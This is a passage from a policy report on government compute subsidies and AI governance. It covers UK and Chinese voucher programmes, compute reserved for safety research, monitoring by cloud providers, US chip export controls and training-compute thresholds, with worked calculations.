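Conditions can also conflict. Isambard's terms forbid commercial use, yet UKRI offers small firms time on the same machine to develop products before launch. These are compatible if development before launch doesn't count as commercial use, or if a firm's award letter changes the terms. The terms also call for users to publish useful results. Full publication could make the protein-design company's model easier to misuse, so a safety reviewer might oppose it.

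Chinese registration requirements are harder to classify because they combine ordinary consumer protection with censorship. Haizhu's inference subsidy depends on registration, as Chen notes, and so do E-Town's model vouchers. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register. They forbid discrimination and invasion of privacy, but also content that threatens the socialist system or national unity. A voucher limited to registered models therefore rewards compliance with both kinds of rule, and registration doesn't prove that a model is safe in the wider sense.

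### Compute reserved for safety research

The UK guarantees compute for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for serious risks. The government's 2025 roadmap gave AISI a dedicated track on AIRR for testing models, trying to break their safeguards and studying the risks of the most capable systems. AISI decides how to use its share, so it doesn't have to compete with university projects.

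Plans for this access predate the roadmap. University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant terms for Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research among the machine's purposes and names AISI's predecessor, the Frontier Model Taskforce, as a user. *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a slide deck on the machine's security, shows AISI's allocation separately from those of the research funders and the university. The government does not appear to have published the size of AISI's allocation.

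AISI can use its own machines to study any model with public weights, at whatever scale its share allows. It still needs permission to test a closed model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

GovAI (2023), an AI governance research centre, argued that giving academics access to large models that private companies had already trained could be a more direct way to scrutinise frontier AI than building a national computing resource.

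AISI also helps fund outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI reports in *The Alignment Project* that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and that recipients could also get cloud computing and credits for using models. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, put the cloud credits from Amazon at up to £5 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, £5 million would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or nearly 5% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Applications are closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

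Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic support the project, so some of the money for safety research comes from companies whose products that research may criticise. In October 2026, Nvidia donated computing power to British AI research (Meese, 2026, *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*). Public compute gives researchers an alternative if a donor dislikes their findings.

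Other programmes treat safety as one priority among several. The NSF included safe and trustworthy AI among NAIRR's first research themes. In Britain, Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" among the fields in which start-ups can win computing time, alongside health, scientific discovery and systems with both civilian and military uses.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

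A regulator can learn who uses the machines without owning or subsidising them. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state.

Under the proposal, cloud companies would protect models and data centres from theft and sabotage, keep records that a regulator could use, verify what customers say about their activities, and help enforce the rules by limiting or ending service. They could do much of this with the billing and technical data they already collect, without reading customers' files.

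GovAI had earlier recommended that compute providers check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs to prevent tax evasion and money laundering. It expected the rule to cover only a handful of customers, which would keep the cost down.

The United States came closest to legally requiring cloud companies to verify and report on their customers. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to write such rules. In January 2024 the department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the developer, not on the company that rents out the machines.

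Governments can still get similar information through contracts. A notice for AIRR's cloud expansion on Find a Tender, the UK's procurement site, requires the supplier to monitor and report on use and to manage security. UKRI and the University of Bristol would continue to handle access agreements. This arrangement would work much like Heim's proposal, but would cover only the compute the government pays for.

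### Large developers and split accounts

The companies building the most capable models need subsidies least. Beijing's largest voucher, about $4 million, is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A developer of that size would refuse the money rather than accept an inspection it disliked. Voucher conditions therefore apply mostly to start-ups and researchers, who are less likely to train the most powerful systems.

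Governments could also cover companies that take no public money by attaching conditions to the chips themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Developers would report major training runs in advance and later submit risk assessments, while auditors of the largest data centres would receive usage reports. Belfield acknowledges that the case for this weakens if better algorithms reduce the need for compute or if developers can spread training across many sites.

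A deposit could also apply to companies that don't need subsidies. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) briefly suggest in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that developers pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set period. This would give companies a reason to prevent harm, but also to hide it. Someone independent would have to decide what counts as a safety problem, and serious harm might appear only after the refund.

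Users can also divide a project to avoid the stricter checks. UKRI doesn't limit how many times one organisation can apply for its 20,000-hour awards. Ten awards would give the protein-design company its 200,000 GPU-hours without peer review. Officials could notice, because every applicant gives a company registration number and has to comply with subsidy limits. They would find it harder to connect applications from ten companies with different names. India's automatic approval of small requests gives applicants a similar reason to divide their projects.

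A customer of commercial clouds can split its computing among several suppliers, none of which sees the customer's total use. Reporting rules for all cloud companies would help if each customer had the same identification number at every supplier and one authority could add up the reports. Such rules would also cover companies that never apply for a voucher. Splitting works much better for inference or small experiments than for one large training run.

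### What usage logs can't show

A small job can be more dangerous than a large one. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 300 hours, or 1.5% of a 20,000-hour award. The logs would look much the same whether the training text was medical notes or instructions for attacking computer networks.

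Officials could learn more by inspecting the data or testing the finished model. Both take time and specialist staff, so it makes sense to vary the level of checking by project. A user with a small, ordinary project might only have to verify an email address and company number. A larger project could need named users, background checks and detailed logs. Projects in sensitive fields such as protein design could get an expert review and a safety test even if they used little compute.

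The cost of the checks also has to be in proportion to the subsidy. At $3 an hour, 200,000 GPU-hours are worth $600,000, so a company would probably accept a $20,000 safety test to get them. It wouldn't accept the same test for 1,000 hours, which are worth $3,000. If the government wants tests for small but sensitive projects, it will have to pay for them.

### Privacy and surveillance

Logs detailed enough to catch misuse also record a lot about ordinary users. Isambard's operators can keep system logs for up to five years, and user and project records until two years after the service ends. They can share personal details with funders, security partners and users' employers. At Cirrus, another British research supercomputer, the operators reserve the right to monitor internet traffic and any data or software on the system, according to its *Personal Data and Privacy Policy*.

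Shared machines need some monitoring, because one user's stolen password can put everybody's work at risk. But researchers may avoid controversial subjects if their employer or the government can see their work. Monitoring is riskier in a country that also controls political speech, where officials could use voucher records to find developers of unapproved models. Instant token subsidies create a billing record at every purchase, but it doesn't have to include the user's questions or the model's answers.

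Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A competitor could learn from Shanghai's form how large a start-up's next model is and how much data went into it. A city that invests in AI companies might be tempted to use one applicant's figures to judge another.

Governments can collect less information without giving up oversight. Belfield suggests anonymised usage reports and describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. In the UK's cloud pilot, outside evaluators will combine and anonymise users' answers before sharing them with the government, unless users permit otherwise.

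But anonymity makes split accounts harder to find, because an auditor can't add up one company's use without knowing which accounts belong to it. An independent body could replace company names with permanent codes and reveal a name only when the company's total use passed a set level or an investigator had a court order. The regulator would then see the largest totals without getting a record of every customer.

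## What subsidised chips do to export controls and compute thresholds

The conditions on a voucher bind only the companies that accept it. Export controls and training-compute thresholds also cover companies that take no public money, but subsidies can weaken both. Export controls work best when a country can't replace the chips it loses, and thresholds work best when the most capable models need unusually large training runs.

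### How US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need an export licence. Its first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the altered chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this by dropping the connection test and relying on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

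**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,840 either way. Under the 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence to be exported to China. Lower limits applied to chips with a high TPP for their size, so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by dividing one large processor into several small ones.

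Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a chip can generate an answer. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market around that gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H20 as a degraded H200. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to 148 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, but gave it faster memory than the H100.

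The table compares the chips on a model with 70 billion weights stored in 70 gigabytes. As in the earlier batching example, the speeds are upper limits that leave out the stored record of each conversation.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,840 | 15,840 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 57 | 48 | 69 |
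| Tokens per second in total, 100 users | 1,060 | 4,800 | 6,900 |

For one user, the H20 generates text about 20% faster than the H100, which has almost seven times its TPP. It stays ahead until about 22 people share the chip, when its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Its larger memory also leaves room for about 20 conversations of 4,000 tokens, compared with seven on the H100. The H20 is much worse at training and at reading long prompts, both of which need a lot of arithmetic.

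In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. The government reversed course in July, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China for the first time. This stops Chinese designers from buying the memory separately and attaching it to their own processors.

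The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the export rules for finished chips in January. BIS now reviews licence applications for China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and total sales of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its US sales.

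The memory limit applies to DRAM, the type of memory used in high-bandwidth stacks. A chip like Groq's, which keeps the model in a different kind of memory on the processor, could apparently stay within that limit even though it reads data at 80,000 gigabytes a second. The processing limit would still apply. As governments fund more unusual inference chips, regulators will probably have to revise these measures more often.

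US permission has not led to large sales. Washington allowed ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and has not explained why.

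Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries. Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Unless the buyer is a US company, the rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling.

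The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, they would do about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train a large model but not for the biggest training runs. A company could try to get more compute by renting from several unconnected data centres.

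This limit counts only arithmetic, so a data centre can install H200s instead of H100s and get 43% more memory bandwidth at the same score. The rule makes domestic data centres, the ones that accept vouchers, more attractive to Chinese start-ups that lose access to machines abroad.

### Whether controls and Chinese subsidies reinforce each other

Critics argue that export controls help China's chip industry. When Nvidia loses sales, Huawei and its domestic rivals gain customers who would otherwise have chosen a better-supported chip. Subsidies then cover part of the extra cost of switching, and the new sales pay for research. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States can no longer do much harm by withholding its own.

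China's market has moved towards domestic chips. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* attributes the expected fall to both US restrictions and China's push for domestic suppliers. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese policy now has an effect of its own, because Beijing is refusing chips that Washington would license.

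If Chinese chipmakers can't increase production, a larger share of their home market won't give China much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after using stockpiled and smuggled memory. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects all Chinese companies together to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world total. It puts growth at 136%, which implies shipments of about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's figure for that year is higher, probably because it includes less powerful chips.

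High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, no Chinese company was making it in volume in November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the manufacturer. Processors seem to be less of a problem. In an older forecast, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which baseline Ascend production would require at most 20,000. DIGITIMES is less optimistic because too many of the advanced chips made in China have faults.

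The memory shortage limits what a subsidy can do because it raises chip prices. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That adds at least 42,000 to 83,000 yuan per card. At the rates in the earlier example, half-price electricity saves about 20,000 yuan over four years on a card that draws 1.4 kilowatts, so the price increase is two to four times the discount.

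The main weakness of Chinese chips was short supply rather than price. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's processing speed at a third of the price. Subsidies that increase demand for a fixed supply of chips mostly raise prices or change who gets the chips.

Export controls and subsidies seem to reinforce each other in building a market for Chinese chips, but they have not yet closed the gap in production. Funding memory factories would do more to weaken US controls than a larger voucher budget, though it would take years to have an effect. If a Chinese manufacturer learns to make high-bandwidth memory in volume, domestic chip designers will already have customers and software.

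### More designers, the same manufacturers

Belfield compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Subsidies increase the number of companies that design chips. China alone has Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu, and other governments are funding start-ups of their own.

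Each new chip designer is another company whose sales a regulator might want to track. It may have different customers, product names and security features, and a small firm may have no staff to check for suspicious buyers. Regulators would also have to test unfamiliar chips to find out how capable they are.

Far fewer companies work in the manufacturing stages. Epoch AI models the world's supply of processor wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as a pool that all designers share. A regulator with the manufacturers' records could see a new designer's production without relying on the designer.

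| Stage | Effect of subsidies | Remaining point of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | More companies in more countries | Conditions on grants and public orders |
| Manufacturing and packaging | Little change outside China so far | Checks on customers and their designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | Some new chips need less of it; China is developing its own | Sales records from three main suppliers |
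| Lithography machines | Little change so far | Export licences for ASML's machines |
| Data centres | More sites, some of them publicly owned | Registers of large sites and customer records |

The US already uses manufacturers this way. TSMC and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. The November rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption if they are based in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence, so it affects Chinese designers but not British ones.

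Inference chips can avoid some of these bottlenecks. A design with all its memory on the processor needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Groq had GlobalFoundries make its first chips with an older manufacturing process, which is harder to control because several companies can provide it. But such a system may need hundreds of chips to run one model, which makes it expensive and conspicuous.

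Subsidies for start-ups that use TSMC add paperwork to compute governance but leave its main points of control in place. Subsidies for a complete domestic supply chain are more serious for foreign governments, which may lose both the records and the ability to stop production. China's government could still monitor its own manufacturers.

### Thresholds for training

Export controls limit who gets chips. Training-compute thresholds impose extra legal duties on models trained with more than a set total number of operations. The thresholds are meant as a rough guide to risk. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or release, but a developer can estimate the compute in advance.

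| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The law presumes systemic risk; developers must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers report serious safety incidents; the largest also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Large developers prepare safety plans and report incidents |
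| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers reported training and safety tests to the government |

In 2024, Belfield argued for compute thresholds on the assumption that larger training runs would continue to drive progress and that this would confine frontier AI to 5 to 10 companies. If better algorithms let a rival build an equally capable model with less compute, that model could stay below the thresholds and escape the extra duties.

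#### Computation after training

Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after release. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU threshold. If customers then generate a trillion tokens a day, inference uses as much compute as the training run every 45 days. Over a year, inference reaches 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the model's legal status doesn't change.

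Many of the tokens generated on subsidised chips may be routine customer-service replies, so counting them all would be a poor measure of risk. But a model can also use the extra computation to reason for longer or run many agents at once. Subsidising inference could therefore increase what a model can do in practice without bringing it closer to a compute threshold.

#### Inference chips in training

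Inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. The model makes its attempts by generating tokens as usual, so an inference chip can run this step while GPUs update the weights.

At two operations per weight to generate a token and six to learn from it, the attempts account for about a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on all of them. Their share of the machine time can be much larger:

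**time = operations ÷ (rated speed × share of rated speed achieved)**

If a chip reaches 5% of its rated speed when generating text and 40% when training, generation takes about 73% of the time. That share rises if the developer discards most of the generated attempts. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a developer might want subsidised inference chips for training.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with greater use of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, but a government shouldn't assume that an inference cluster will only serve customers.

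Some of this work can count under the laws. The EU AI Act includes computation for generating synthetic training data before release, and California's law includes reinforcement learning, though it doesn't specify whether the attempts themselves count. Regulators would still need to know which generated tokens the developer used for training, which a bill from an inference provider wouldn't show.

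### A subsidised allocation against the thresholds

The number of operations a public award can support is:

**operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × rated operations per second × share of rated speed achieved**

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. Reaching the EU threshold therefore takes about 7 million GPU-hours, and reaching the American ones takes about 70 million. The table assumes all the compute goes into one successful training run. For the Chinese vouchers, it includes the user's own share of the bill and assumes a rental price of $3 an hour.

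| Allocation | GPU-hours | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Largest UK Open Access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 20% | 2% |
| Beijing's largest voucher | 2.7 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38% | 4% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47 million | 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 670% | 67% |
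| Shanghai's whole voucher budget at 30% | 93 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,330% | 133% |

No single award outside Shanghai comes close to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Shanghai doesn't cap its ordinary voucher, but one company would have to take about three-quarters of the city's voucher budget to reach that level. A project could cross the EU threshold if the UK government gave it the whole of Isambard-AI for about 54 days.

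A small award could still matter in a sensitive field. The hypothetical protein-design company's 200,000 GPU-hours would provide 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is almost three times the threshold for biological models in the revoked US order but well below a general threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>.

Users can also start from a model that someone else trained. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B and released the weights. The largest UK award could add about 5% to that training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

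Fixed thresholds will also miss a growing number of capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, the rate BlueDot Impact reports, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could take 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over three years, which is as much as Beijing's largest voucher could support now. A company with that voucher would then have enough compute to train the model, though it would still need the right data and expertise.

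A lower threshold would cover more of these models but also many harmless ones, so public programmes still need to consider a project's subject and starting model as well as its size.

### Racing, access and concentrated power

Subsidies can intensify competition between countries if they are large enough to affect what rivals can build and if rivals respond with their own subsidies. Governments and companies may then have less time for safety tests or be less willing to delay a risky model.

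This argument is much stronger for national infrastructure than for vouchers. China's draft plan to spend $295 billion on data centres could change how much compute its leading developers have, while Beijing's largest voucher is too small to worry OpenAI or Google. The United States, in its January rule, also justifies its export policy partly by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". But there is little direct evidence that compute subsidies have led developers to cut safety work, so this part of the argument rests mostly on how companies can be expected to behave under competitive pressure.

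Wider access has a clearer benefit when the recipients are academics or safety researchers, who can test systems that companies would otherwise examine alone. The same compute could help somebody develop dangerous capabilities, so the benefit depends on who receives the compute and under what conditions. The benefit is weaker when the recipient is a start-up whose subsidised product simply increases demand for a leading company's model.

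Subsidies also spread power less than one might expect from the number of recipients. A thousand companies with vouchers may still rent from the same few cloud providers, and Nvidia's deal with Groq shows that an independent chip design can end up with the market leader. Publicly owned computers do more to spread control because the owner can decide who uses them, but they also give the government more power.

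Governments could also pay for chips that make AI easier to govern. Belfield suggests starting with a unique ID number for each advanced chip and a register of owners. Random audits would follow, and later some chips could have built-in features that help verify their location or use. Start-ups have little reason to add such features unless customers ask for them. A public buyer can ask before the design is final, as the UK could with its planned £250 million order for specialised hardware. The main published requirement for the first UK order was performance, so the security benefit is still mostly hypothetical.

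### What an international limit would require

Belfield proposes an international agency to check national rules on frontier AI, supported by a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries that failed the agency's checks would not be allowed to import advanced chips. He compares the arrangement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

That penalty works only on countries that need imports. If subsidies help a country build a complete supply chain, the country can leave the agreement and keep making chips. The agreement would therefore have to cover domestic production as well as trade, and governments would have to report the factories, memory plants and chip designers they support.

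Governments would also have to declare publicly funded inference clusters, since developers could use them for reinforcement learning. Idle machines would need particular attention because a large data centre with few customers could hide a training run more easily than a busy one. A cluster of 100,000 well-connected H100s could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. Vouchers that fill idle machines with ordinary work would slightly reduce the risk of a hidden run, as long as inspectors could check that the work was real.

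Countries would have to choose what to limit. A cap on the operations used in training would encourage governments to subsidise inference instead, especially if it didn't count the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. A cap on chips would also restrict harmless uses.

A chip cap would force each country to decide who gets its share. Extra capacity in one city would leave less for another, so cities could no longer treat vouchers and new data centres as purely local policy. National officials would need to combine records from every programme. That would be difficult in China, where hundreds of local governments can offer support and many don't publish what they pay.
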